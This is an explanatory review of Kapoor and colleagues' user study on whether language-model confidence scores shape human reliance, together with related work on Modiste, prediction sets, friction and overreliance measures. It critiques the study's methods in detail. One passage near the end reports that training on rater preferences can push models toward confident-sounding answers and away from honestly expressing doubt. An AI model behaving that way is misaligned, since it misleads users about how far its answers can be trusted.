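# Sanyam Kapoor's user study on how language models' confidence scores affect human reliance

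## What did the study test, and how was it run?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones, so readers have little basis for judging which to believe. One proposed remedy is a confidence score, a percentage shown beside each answer and meant to give the probability that the answer is correct. Computer scientists have put a lot of work into making these percentages accurate. A separate question is whether people who see them pay attention to them and then make better use of the model.

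*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) is mostly about accuracy, but its last experiment studied how people use a model's confidence scores. Participants took a multiple-choice exam with a model's answers in front of them, with or without a confidence score, and the researchers recorded when each person agreed with the model. They hoped to find that "users are more likely to adopt calibrated uncertainty scores". They noted that many earlier papers had cited human-AI collaboration as the reason for wanting good confidence scores, but none had tested the scores on actual users. The experiment tests whether people use the score at all when deciding whether to follow an answer more directly than it tests whether calibrated confidence improves collaboration, which is the question in its heading.

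The user study was a late addition. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research presented at a workshop in March 2024, has seven authors and consists of benchmark tests, with no user study even in the appendix. Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller joined afterwards, and very probably the user study came in with them. All three had worked on Modiste, the web tool on which the study ran. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Modiste in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* to learn which kind of help suits which person. The latest online revision of Kapoor and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, keeps the ten authors and the exact abstract from the conference proceedings, which ends with a sentence on the user study. The authors call the study preliminary in that revision.

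### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then of the answers it marks 70%, about 70% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts N answers by their confidence scores into B bins of equal width (ten is typical, so 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin one compares the average score with the share of answers that are correct, and then one averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

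$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{|b_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b_j) - \text{acc}(b_j)\bigr|$$

Here |b_j| is the number of answers in bin j, conf(b_j) is their average score, and acc(b_j) is the share of them that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a score of 95%, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 65%, and 22 of those (55%) are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

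Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Kapoor and colleagues measured it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. In the example, 67 correct and 33 incorrect answers make 2,211 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 810 pairs and ties in 1,071, so AUROC is about 61%.

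Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and vice versa. If a model is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 60%, its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 50%, so the scores don't help a user decide which answers to doubt. If the same model instead gives all its correct answers 25% and all its incorrect ones 15%, its AUROC is 100%, but its expected calibration error is 51 points. A user who worked out the pattern could then sort the answers perfectly, but one who took the percentages at face value would reject them all.

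### Three scores for the same answers

The researchers had the model answer each exam question once, choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step, and computed the confidence scores afterwards. Participants in different conditions could therefore see the same answer with a different confidence score.

The zero-shot score comes from the model as it is, with no extra training. The researchers feed the question and the answer back to the model, followed by a true-or-false prompt, and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

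$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.10, the score is 0.30 out of 0.40, or 75%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.60, which is spread over all the other words the model might have produced.

To produce the fine-tuned score, the researchers trained the model to predict whether its own answers were correct. They took about 20,000 questions from 16 public collections, which included science exams, common-sense puzzles and reading comprehension, had the model answer them, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. Given a question, the model's answer and a choice between "no" and "yes", the model was trained to predict the mark. The score is the probability of "yes". The researchers used low-rank adapters, small sets of additional numbers that change a model's output while its original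 weights stay fixed, so the unmodified model could still supply the answers. The study's exam questions came from a collection that was not among the 16.

During training, the researchers added a penalty that keeps the adapted model close to the original. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, but it raised AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The researchers also tested fine-tuning on 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training data. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the model that most of the user study's results concern, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 47.1% to 70.2%, but calibration error also rose slightly, from 52.7% to 56.1%. Fine-tuning may therefore make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar material without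 making them better calibrated.

The paper compares three training methods, called Probe, LoRA and LoRA + Prompt. The procedure just described is LoRA + Prompt. In the passage on the user study, the authors refer once to "LoRA + Probe", which matches none of the three and is almost certainly a slip.

The random score is drawn for each question from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Kapoor and colleagues label it the control in their conference slides. Because the score is unrelated to the answer, it lacks both discrimination and calibration. Its AUROC is 50%, apart from chance variation, and its expected calibration error would be about 25 points for a model that is right half the time.

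### The exam

Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All were based in the United States and spoke English as a first language. The base pay was $4.50 for a session expected to take about 30 minutes, a rate of $9 an hour. Participants also expected a bonus for correct answers. The bonus is listed as "up to $10" in the appendix, but as up to a rate of $10 an hour on the instruction screens. If that rate includes the base pay, participants could earn at most $5.00 for the half hour, of which the bonus was at most 50 cents. The researchers eventually paid the bonus to everyone.

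The study used the 180 questions that Bhatt and colleagues had chosen for Modiste, in three fixed batches of 60. They come from MMLU, a standard benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each participant got one batch, assigned at random.

The later study inherited all of Bhatt and colleagues' choices about which questions to use. They wanted an exam on which people would differ in their strengths, and after several pilot studies they settled on elementary mathematics, high school biology, high school computer science and US foreign policy. They kept only questions of at most 150 characters, for ease of reading, which left 264 in mathematics but just 47 in computer science. With 15 questions per topic in each of three batches, 45 of those 47 must have gone into the exam. In foreign policy they favored questions that pilot participants had answered correctly, so that people who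 knew the subject could show it. In mathematics they deliberately lowered the model's accuracy to imitate a situation without good help. These choices made sense for a tool that decides when to offer help, but they also make the 180 questions far from a random sample of MMLU.

The procedure also came from Modiste. Participants saw the questions in shuffled order, each with its topic. They had to wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, a delay Bhatt and colleagues had introduced to encourage people to seriously try each problem. Yellow highlighting marked the model's answer among the options, and the confidence score appeared in blue. The instructions said participants could use or ignore the model's answer. The screen introducing the score said they would also see the model's confidence in its prediction, but did not explain how the percentage was computed.

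After every question, participants learned whether they had been right and whether the model had been right, and they saw a running total of their results. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback could have let people work out, perhaps quickly, how reliable the model was without looking at its confidence scores. Outside an experiment, users often never learn whether the model was right.

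Participants saw the question, the model's answer and its confidence score together, before choosing an answer themselves, so the data contain only their final choices. The researchers could therefore observe reliance only as agreement with the model. They could not distinguish participants who switched to the model's answer from those who would have chosen it anyway.

From these records they computed each person's accuracy on the exam, how agreement with the model varied with its confidence score, and reliance sensibility, a measure from the Modiste paper. Reliance sensibility is the share of questions on which a person either agreed with a correct model answer or rejected an incorrect one. A person who always follows a model that is right 70% of the time has a reliance sensibility of 70%, and can score higher only by rejecting more incorrect answers than correct ones.

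### Why the researchers changed models

The study reused both the questions and the answers from Modiste. Bhatt and colleagues had collected the answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 had already succeeded when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 answered 91% of the exam questions correctly in computer science, 89% in biology and 87% in foreign policy. In mathematics it answered 29% correctly, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

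Participants overwhelmingly followed GPT-3.5's answers, whatever the confidence score. Kapoor and colleagues call this rational, given how often the model was right, and simple arithmetic supports them. In a batch, GPT-3.5 would make about five mistakes on the 45 questions outside mathematics and ten or eleven on the 15 mathematics questions. Always agreeing with it gives a reliance sensibility of 74%, and agreeing except in mathematics gives about 85%. Participants could see each question's topic and learned of the model's errors through feedback, so they could work out the second rule without using the confidence score. The score could improve on that rule only by helping them spot the few mistakes in the other three topics and the few correct answers in mathematics.

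So the researchers replaced GPT-3.5's answers with answers to the same 180 questions from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model with public weights, to get what they describe as a more nuanced performance profile. They could also train Mistral to produce the confidence score for its own answers. GPT-3.5's weights are closed, so nobody outside OpenAI could fit adapters to it, and the fine-tuned score for its answers had to come from a different model.

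### Conditions and group sizes

One group took the exam with no model at all, and its instructions did not mention one. The other groups saw Mistral's answers in one of four forms:

- the answer alone
- the answer with a random score
- the answer with the zero-shot score
- the answer with the fine-tuned score

There were also groups with GPT-3.5's answers, whose results the authors report in the appendix.

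Each condition had 20 participants, except for one that had an extra person because of the random allocation. We can infer from the total of 181 that there were nine groups, as one would expect if the GPT-3.5 answers came in the same four forms as Mistral's and both models were compared with a single no-model group. Because the GPT-3.5 sessions prompted the switch to Mistral, they must have started earlier, so the researchers cannot have assigned people at random between the two models.

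By this count, the 181 people whom the main text describes as taking an exam with Mistral 7B Instruct include many who did not. Only about 80 people saw Mistral's answers, and 60 of them also saw a confidence score, with 20 people for each of the three kinds of score. Each person answered 60 questions, so each group of 20 made about 1,200 decisions, and six or seven people in each group answered any given question.

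## What did it find, and does it show that calibration changes reliance?

Participants who saw the fine-tuned score agreed with Mistral's answers more often when the score was high than when it was low, but those who saw the random score did not. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that people use confidence scores to decide when to follow a model, as long as the scores are reliable. The pattern is probably real, but it is weak evidence for this conclusion, because agreement could have risen with the fine-tuned score even if nobody had looked at it. Average accuracy was about the same whichever score people saw.

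### How agreement varied with the score

The main results are three density plots, one for each kind of score, each based on 20 participants. Each plot shows the distribution of scores as two curves, one for answers that participants accepted and one for answers they rejected. Participants agreed more often when the score was higher if the curve for accepted answers lies further to the right, and agreement did not vary with the score if the curves coincide.

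The zero-shot scores bunch between about 30% and 50%, and the two curves look much alike. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the scores being so close together that they carry little signal. The fine-tuned scores run from about 40% to 70%, and the curves separate, with more agreement at higher scores. The random scores range from 0 to 100%, and agreement does not visibly change across that range. Kapoor and colleagues report the strongest contrast for the fine-tuned score.

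Kapoor and colleagues report no agreement rates or significance tests for these results. Agreement rises with the fine-tuned score, but a reader can't tell whether it rises from 60% to 70% or from 40% to 90%. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, they answered that all their figures have error bars, but the captions for the user study mention none. The plots of overall accuracy mark quartiles, which show how much participants differed from each other, not how certain any difference between groups is. Bhatt and colleagues had run significance tests when they compared groups in their own experiments with Modiste. Kapoor and colleagues had good reasons for giving up on GPT-3.5, and they disclose the change, but a significance test matters more when the positive result comes from the second model tried.

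Some participants described their own rules for using the confidence scores in comments at the end of the session. One was "very skeptical" of answers with a score below 50%. Another thought the question through when the score was below 45% and nearly always agreed with the model when it was above. A third grew comfortable with any answer scored above 40%. A fourth hardly used the score and followed the model regardless of it when they had no idea of the answer.

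These comments are the best evidence in the study that some people read the scores and acted on them. But they are a selection, and the authors do not say which kind of score each person had seen. This matters because a 50% cut-off would reject nearly all the zero-shot scores, half the random ones and only the lower part of the fine-tuned range.

### Accuracy

Accuracy differed most between participants who had no model and those who had one in any form. Kapoor and colleagues connect this with the questions, many of which are hard for non-experts. Adding a confidence score did not clearly raise average accuracy, but with 20 people in a group, only a large gain would have stood out. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 points.

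Kapoor and his coauthors report that scores helped the weakest participants most. This means that the low end of the accuracy distribution was higher in groups with a score, not that particular people improved, since nobody took the exam both with and without one. The bottom quarter of a group of 20 is five people, and one or two who clicked through carelessly could produce such a difference. The claim is also about confidence scores in general. The coauthors do not say whether the random score helped weak participants too, and if it did, calibration cannot be the reason.

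Why might people respond to a score and gain nothing on average? One possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, lies in the arithmetic of multiple-choice questions. Take someone with no idea of the answer. If the model is right with probability p, following it succeeds with probability p. Rejecting it and picking one of the other three options at random succeeds with probability (1 − p)/3. Following is better whenever

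$$p > \frac{1-p}{3}, \quad\text{that is, whenever } p > 25\%.$$

Almost all the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores were above 25%. If they were even roughly calibrated on this exam, a participant with no view of their own should have followed the model every time, as the fourth commenter did. Such a person would have lost marks by following the model only when its score was above 45% or 50%. The score could help only someone who had a rival answer and needed to decide which was more likely to be right. The account of the user study gives neither the scores' calibration error nor their AUROC, so we don't know how well calibrated they were on these 180 questions.

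### Reliance sensibility

The researchers also plotted reliance sensibility, again without printing the values. This is the share of questions on which a person accepted a correct model answer or rejected an incorrect one. If the model is right on 40 of 60 questions, a person who always agrees with it scores 67%. A person who accepts 36 of the correct answers and rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect ones scores 46/60, or 77%.

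The reliance sensibility measure does not require a person to rely on the model. Suppose someone never looks at the model's answers, knows half the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. On average, their choices match 25 of the model's 40 correct answers and differ from 17.5 of its 20 incorrect ones, for a reliance sensibility of 71%. Someone who always agrees with the model has a lower reliance sensibility, 67%, but gets more questions right (67% compared with 62.5%). Rejecting a wrong answer counts as sensible even when the person then chooses another wrong answer, so a group could improve on this measure while doing worse on the exam.

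Bhatt and colleagues, who devised the measure, found that participants with higher reliance sensibility tended to make fewer errors on the last ten questions. The correlations were −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions of Modiste, with ten people using each. Part of that relationship follows from how the measure is defined, since accepting a correct answer both lowers error and raises reliance sensibility.

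### Agreement can rise even if nobody reads the score

A useful confidence score is higher, on average, when the model is right. People who know some of the answers also agree with the model more often when it is right. So their agreement will rise with the score whether or not they can see the score. Kapoor and colleagues do not consider this explanation, and the reasoning and figures that follow are not theirs.

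Suppose a person knows half the answers, copies the model on the other half and ignores its confidence score. The model is right on 80% of the questions where its confidence is high and 40% where it is low, and which answers the person knows is unrelated to the model's confidence or accuracy.

- On high-confidence questions, the person copies the model on half. On the half they know, they agree whenever the model is right, which is 80% of the time. Agreement is 50% + 0.8 × 50% = 90%.
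- On low-confidence questions, the same calculation gives 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%.

In general, if the person knows a share k of the answers, and the model's accuracy at score s is a(s), then

$$\text{agreement}(s) = 1 - k\,\bigl(1 - a(s)\bigr).$$

With k fixed, agreement rises wherever the model's accuracy rises, even though the person ignores the score. In a density plot, this person would look like someone using the score. They would accept 27 of 30 high-confidence answers and reject 3, and accept 21 of 30 low-confidence answers and reject 9. High-confidence answers would then make up 56% of the accepted answers but only 25% of the rejected ones.

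The formula also predicts the other two plots. If the zero-shot score hardly separates Mistral's right answers from its wrong ones, a(s) is nearly flat, and so is agreement. The random score is unrelated to accuracy, so agreement is flat there too. People who ignored all three scores would have produced the same contrast between the plots, even though it looks like the result of a controlled experiment in which only the good score had an effect.

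Participants could also have arrived at the same pattern by working out from the topics and the feedback where the model was weak. One of Bhatt and colleagues' participants, who saw no confidence score, described doing this. The participant noticed that the model struggled with mathematics, so they stopped agreeing with it there and relied on it heavily elsewhere. The fine-tuned score probably contains some of the same information. In a separate test, Kapoor and colleagues trained a model on data in which they had swapped the original answers for incorrect ones but kept the original marks, so the model could learn only which questions tend to go wrong. Its scores were clearly worse than the normal fine-tuned ones but still surprisingly good, about as good as those from the simplest of the three training methods. This suggests that the fine-tuned score partly reflects how difficult the question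 is, which people can judge to some extent for themselves.

It is hard to guess how large this background rise was in the actual study, because people and models often find the same questions hard. If the person in the example knew 70% of the answers where the model was confident and 30% where it was not, agreement would be 86% and 82%, a gap of only 4 points. Showing the score might then account for most of the plotted rise.

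### The missing comparison

The study included a group that could settle much of this. Twenty people saw Mistral's answers with no score. Since the researchers computed the scores separately from the answers, each answer those people saw also has a fine-tuned score, which stayed hidden from them. One can sort their decisions by that hidden score and see how steeply their agreement rises. Only the extra steepness among people who did see the score is an effect of showing it:

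$$\text{effect} = \bigl(A^{\text{shown}}_{\text{high}} - A^{\text{shown}}_{\text{low}}\bigr) - \bigl(A^{\text{hidden}}_{\text{high}} - A^{\text{hidden}}_{\text{low}}\bigr)$$

Here A is the rate of agreement at high or low scores. In the first example, the person who ignores the score has a gap of 20 points. Another person with the same knowledge reads the score, copies the model only when its confidence is high and otherwise guesses. This person agrees on 90% of high-confidence questions and 32.5% of low-confidence ones, a gap of 57.5 points. The effect of the score is the difference between the two gaps, 37.5 points. The paper does not report this calculation, which needs no new participants. The groups with the zero-shot and random scores could serve as further comparisons because they saw the same answers.

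The team knew that it is hard to infer reliance from agreement. In a footnote to the Modiste paper, Bhatt and colleagues write that they cannot directly deduce whether, or how much, a participant relied on the model, because they do not know what that person would have answered without it. Other researchers agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people's overestimation of their own competence, restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, because the other cases are not clear evidence of reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prior prediction in its definition of reliance. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, recent studies routinely record a participant's answer before showing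 the AI's advice.

The group with no model can partly substitute for those missing first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such a group where the data contain no first answers. For each case, it measures the share of unaided people who disagree with the AI, then calculates what fraction of that disagreement the advice removed. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, only six or seven people per group answered each question, so this method would require pooling questions with similar scores.

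Even then, the method would not show whether people used the score. Suppose the person who knows half the answers and copies the rest would, without the model, guess where they now copy. They would agree with the model on 52.5% of high-confidence questions and 32.5% of low-confidence ones, compared with 90% and 70% when they see its answers. The advice therefore closes 79% of the gap to full agreement on high-confidence questions and 56% on low-confidence ones, although the score had no influence. The rates differ because the person knows better in a larger share of the disagreements when the model's confidence is low. Isolating the score's effect still requires a comparison with the group that saw answers without scores.

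### What the random score can show

The random score had no visible effect on agreement. It was the only score that varied independently of the question, so any link between it and agreement would have had to come from people reading it or from chance. This makes it the study's only clean test of whether a displayed percentage influences people.

Participants may have ignored the percentages altogether, or they may have read them at first and stopped once they noticed that they were useless. The feedback made this easy to notice. Whatever the model's accuracy, one question in five would on average combine a score above 80% with a wrong answer or a score below 20% with a right one, or about twelve questions in an exam of 60. If people learned from these mismatches, their agreement should have followed the random score only for the first few questions. The researchers could have checked this,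 because each participant saw the questions in a shuffled order, but they do not break the results down by position in the exam.

The study could also have missed a small effect. Suppose people agreed with the model on about 70% of questions. With about 600 decisions where the score was above 50% and 600 where it was below, the margin of error on the difference in agreement would be around 5 points, and wider if participants differed in how they reacted to the score.

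### Calibration or discrimination?

Even if the missing comparison showed that the fine-tuned score changed people's decisions, calibration might not be the cause. The fine-tuned and zero-shot scores also differed in discrimination and spread. Spread could matter because someone who sees scores of 38% and 42% has little reason to treat the answers differently, however well calibrated the scores are.

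No two conditions in the study differed only in calibration, which would require changing the percentages while keeping their order. For example, subtracting 30 points from every fine-tuned score would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. People who take the percentages at face value would then reject far more answers, while those who respond to whether a score is high or low for this model would behave much as before once they got used to the new range.

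Kapoor and colleagues write of the confidence scores that users "use their relative magnitude to modulate their decision to use an LLM". This summary fits discrimination better than calibration, because relative magnitude concerns how the scores rank answers. In the caption to the density plots, however, they credit the result to improved calibration.

### The authors' reservations

Kapoor and colleagues qualify their headline claim. They call the study preliminary, say that the subject needs a study of its own, and ask for future work to "disentangle the effects of calibration from how humans choose to leverage uncertainties". They also give three reasons for caution.

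Participants received feedback after each question. The authors suggest that scores could matter more in ordinary use, where people often have no such feedback. That is plausible, but the feedback may also have made the scores more useful. The fine-tuned score rarely went above 70%, so participants had to learn from experience that 65% was about as high as Mistral's scores got. Without feedback, some might have taken 65% as a warning not to trust the answer.

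The second is the difficulty of the exam. People who are more confident in their own answers might behave in more varied ways, including being more willing to overrule the model. The third is the numeric format. People do not always handle probabilities well, and the authors think other ways of expressing confidence might work better.

Most people will meet the study through its abstract or conference slides, which include little of this caution. The abstract says the user study shows that "uncertainty estimates inform human use of LLMs". The slides repeat the sentence about relative magnitude but omit the call to disentangle the effects of calibration, which comes soon after it in the paper.

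## How does the study fit with Umang Bhatt's and Katherine Collins's other work?

Kapoor and colleagues kept the model's answer on the screen and varied the score beside it. Two of the co-authors, Umang Bhatt and Katherine Collins, have spent several years studying how to get people to rely on AI only when it helps them. In other experiments they have shown people a list of possible answers instead of one, hidden the model on some questions, and required an extra click to see its output. They treat a confidence score as one tool among several, and think it can be useful even when people don't see it.

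### Earlier work on uncertainty

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argued for showing users a model's uncertainty, because it helps them judge when to trust the model, provided that the uncertainty is well calibrated and well communicated. Calibration alone is not enough, because people misread probabilities. In a survey they cite, 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Other research they review suggests that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. They wrote that the aim should be appropriate trust, not simply more trust. A person's overall trust should match how good the system is, which resembles calibration, and it should be higher for the things the system does well than for those it does badly, which resembles discrimination.

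A model can express uncertainty with a list of candidate answers instead of a percentage. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested lists built to contain the right answer about 90% of the time, with a long list signalling doubt. Fifteen people saw the model's top answer while labelling 18 images, and another fifteen saw a list instead. The people with lists trusted the model more (8.0 compared with 5.9 on a ten-point scale), but both groups got 76% right, even though the researchers had included six images on which the top answer was wrong and the list contained the right one.

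Accuracy did improve in a second experiment, with 60 people, when the model withheld its list on some images and left the decision to the person. Participants in this group got 76% right, compared with 67% for those who always saw a list. Part of the gain came from three of the 15 images, which the researchers had picked because the model's list left out the right answer. People who saw those lists chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. On the other 12 images, the group with some lists withheld saw shorter lists and got 88% right, compared with 81% for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

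People also have to weigh the model's confidence against their own. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe birds in photographs by giving a probability for each option, such as each possible wing color. Most people were reasonably calibrated, although the many zeros they correctly gave to rare options make that result look better, and a few were very poorly calibrated. On average they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. A good confidence score can't fully make up for this. Suppose someone is right only 80% of the time when they feel certain, and the model disagrees with them, with a well-calibrated score of 90%. Feeling certain, they will keep their own answer, and if their errors are unrelated to the model's, they will be wrong more often than not.

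### Modiste: choosing the support for each question

Kapoor and colleagues used Modiste only as an interface for showing questions and answers. Bhatt and colleagues built it to decide whether a particular person should get help on a particular question, and of what kind. Let r_A(x; h) be the probability that person h gets question x wrong when they have support A. The best policy π* picks the support with the lowest error:

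$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_{A}\; r_A(x;h)$$

Nobody knows these error rates for a new user, so Modiste estimates them while the person works. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best by playing them. For each question, Modiste does the following:

1. It places the question on a two-dimensional map where similar questions lie close together. The exam's four topics form separate clusters.
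2. For each form of support, it estimates how often this person gets questions like this one wrong.
3. It picks the support with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries another one to learn more about it.
4. It records whether the person's answer is right and updates the estimates.

Bhatt and colleagues tried two versions. The first, KNN (for "k-nearest neighbors"), uses the eight most similar questions that the person has already answered. Suppose they answered five with the model's help, getting one wrong, and three alone, getting two wrong. The estimated error is 20% with the model and 67% without it, so KNN offers the model's help. It assigns support at random for the first 25 questions and for about one in ten after that, so in a 60-question exam it can personalize the help on at most 35. The second version, LinUCB, assumes that error changes linearly across the map. It subtracts a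 bonus from each option's estimated error, and the bonus is larger where it has less data, so it favors options it has rarely tried.

Neither version needs a measure of the model's confidence. In their appendix, Bhatt and colleagues list a confidence score among the forms of support Modiste could offer, along with explanations, prediction sets, other people's opinions and no help at all. In these terms, Kapoor and colleagues compared fixed policies, because each participant got the same kind of support on every question. Modiste could in principle learn to show a score only to the people it helps, or only on some topics, but Bhatt and colleagues' experiments did not include confidence scores as an option.

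Eighty people took part in the main experiment, 30 with images and 50 with the MMLU exam. The image task had five kinds of animal, and the researchers distorted every picture except those of birds. A simulated model was right only about deer and cats, and a consensus of human labellers was informative only about horses and frogs. Both versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed policy, and KNN did significantly better than every alternative. However, each condition had only five people, and the researchers had designed the task so that no single form of support would be enough. They had also decided which support was reliable for which animal, so nearly everyone needed the same help with a given picture. The result is therefore better evidence that Modiste can learn where each kind of help works than that it can detect differences between people.

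The exam had more room for such differences, and Modiste's advantage disappeared there. With ten people per condition, participants did better with either version of Modiste than with no model, but on average no better than when they always saw the model's answers. Most people did better with the model, so hiding it had little benefit. Results varied less between participants with Modiste, especially with KNN. In mathematics, where the model was weak, Modiste often hid its answers from people who were good at the subject.

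Modiste controls whether a person sees the model's answer, but it has no influence over what they do with it after that. Bhatt and colleagues interpret the negative correlations between reliance sensibility and error to mean that Modiste worked less well for people who relied on the model at the wrong times. A confidence score is meant to help people decide whether to rely on an answer they can already see.

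Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard tested adaptive support on a larger scale in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had 142 people choose exercise plans while a system picked among four kinds of support at random. They used these records to train policies for choosing the support, whereas Modiste starts with no data. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received support optimized for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people with any other kind. Policies meant to help people learn the task beat the accuracy policy on learning only in the first of these experiments, and only among people with little inclination for demanding thinking.

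The Harvard system used the AI's uncertainty as one input when choosing what to show, so confidence could affect reliance without anyone having to interpret a percentage. The drawback is that users can't judge an answer the system has withheld.

### Adding friction

Hiding the model takes a choice away from the user. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the milder measure of making the model's answer slightly harder to get. They extended Modiste's interface and used questions from the same four topics. All 100 participants first took a quiz of 20 questions, five per topic, and then answered 40 more with the option of clicking a button to see the model's answer. The 47 in the baseline group needed only one click. The other 53 had to click a second button to confirm that they wanted to see the answer on any topic where their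 quiz score was higher than the model's average. This step also showed them how many questions out of ten the model gets right on that topic and how many they could expect to get right themselves.

The model's answers came from Modiste, but the researchers made the foreign policy and computer science answers worse so that more people would encounter the second button.

| Topic | Model's accuracy (approx.) | People who got the second button (of 53) | Accuracy, baseline group | Accuracy, friction group | Baseline group's estimate of the model's accuracy |
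|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% | 63% |
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% | 53% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% | 60% |

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four topics, though Collins and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a graph. Because accuracy did not change significantly, they conclude that friction can reduce overreliance with little loss of accuracy. But with standard errors of 4 to 6 points in each group, the study could have missed a change in accuracy of about ten points. Fewer clicks also don't necessarily mean less overreliance, since some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity, and one enjoyed seeing the model get a question wrong after answering it correctly themselves.

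The drop in biology surprised the researchers, because no participant had a second button for that topic. They suggest that reading about the model's weakness in other topics made people doubt it in general, or that the reminders made them more confident in themselves. Participants' estimates of their own and the model's accuracy moved in the expected directions, but the changes were small compared with the margins of error. The model was right about 90% of the time in biology and participants only 67%, so they had most to gain from looking at its answers there. A warning that discourages overreliance on the model in one topic may therefore cause people to rely on it too little in another.

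The reminder is a kind of confidence score for a whole topic instead of a single answer, shown next to the person's own expected score. Because it always came with the extra click, the study can't separate the effect of the information from that of the inconvenience. Several participants mentioned the information when explaining why they had not clicked. The information was not always reliable, because a person needed two correct answers out of five in the quiz to count as better than a model that is right 30% of the time, and someone guessing among four options gets at least two right 37% of the time.

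After each test question, participants in the baseline group learned whether the model had been right if they had looked at its answer. At the end, they still put its accuracy between 53% and 63% in every topic, when it ranged from 30% to 90%. This makes it less likely that most people in Kapoor and colleagues' study worked out for themselves which topics Mistral was bad at, although they saw every answer and had more questions per topic to learn from.

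### Measuring overreliance beyond single answers

In all these experiments, each question has one right answer and each person makes one decision about it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (September 2025) argues that this setting is too narrow for the way people now use language models. Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford is the first of its 17 authors, Collins is the second and Bhatt is the last. A revised version cites work from 2026.

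Ibrahim and colleagues also object to treating agreement as reliance, a criticism that applies to the study Bhatt and Collins co-authored with Kapoor the year before. Two older measures avoid this problem. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and weight of advice is how far they move from their first answer toward the AI's. If someone's first estimate is 100, the AI says 200 and they settle on 150, the weight of advice is 50%. But both measures require a first answer and a clear moment when the advice arrives.

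In a conversation with a chatbot, the model's influence can build up over many turns and may affect how a person frames a problem before they ask for a solution. A long reply can be partly right, and the reader may accept one claim in it while rejecting another. For relationship or career advice, there may be no correct answer to compare the reply with.

They propose several measures in response to these difficulties. For writing, researchers could compare a person's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence, to see how much of the model's wording the person used. For conversations, they could track whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. They could also record whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, since someone who relies heavily on a model and rarely checks it may be overrelying even when its answers are right. In controlled studies with planted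 errors, they could plot how often people follow the model against how often it is correct. Kapoor and colleagues could draw a rough version of that curve from their own data, using agreement as a proxy for reliance.

Where there is no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, even if that means waiting days or weeks. Someone would overrely if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted. This definition seems too broad, because it includes people who follow good advice but are unlucky, and people who would have failed anyway. Their definition of underreliance does take into account what would otherwise have happened, since it applies only if relying on the model would have brought success.

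The remedies Ibrahim and colleagues recommend include calibrated uncertainty, friction at critical decisions and better education of users. A model could express doubt in words or with a confidence score. They acknowledge that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier systems that predicted a single label. Training can also discourage models from expressing doubt honestly, because the people who rate their answers often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues do not expect better models to solve the problem, since errors become harder to spot as the answers around them become more convincing.

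## Do other experiments agree that confidence scores improve reliance?

People in other experiments also responded to confidence displays, but there is much less evidence that they made better decisions as a result. In one of the few experiments where accuracy did improve, the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the scores.

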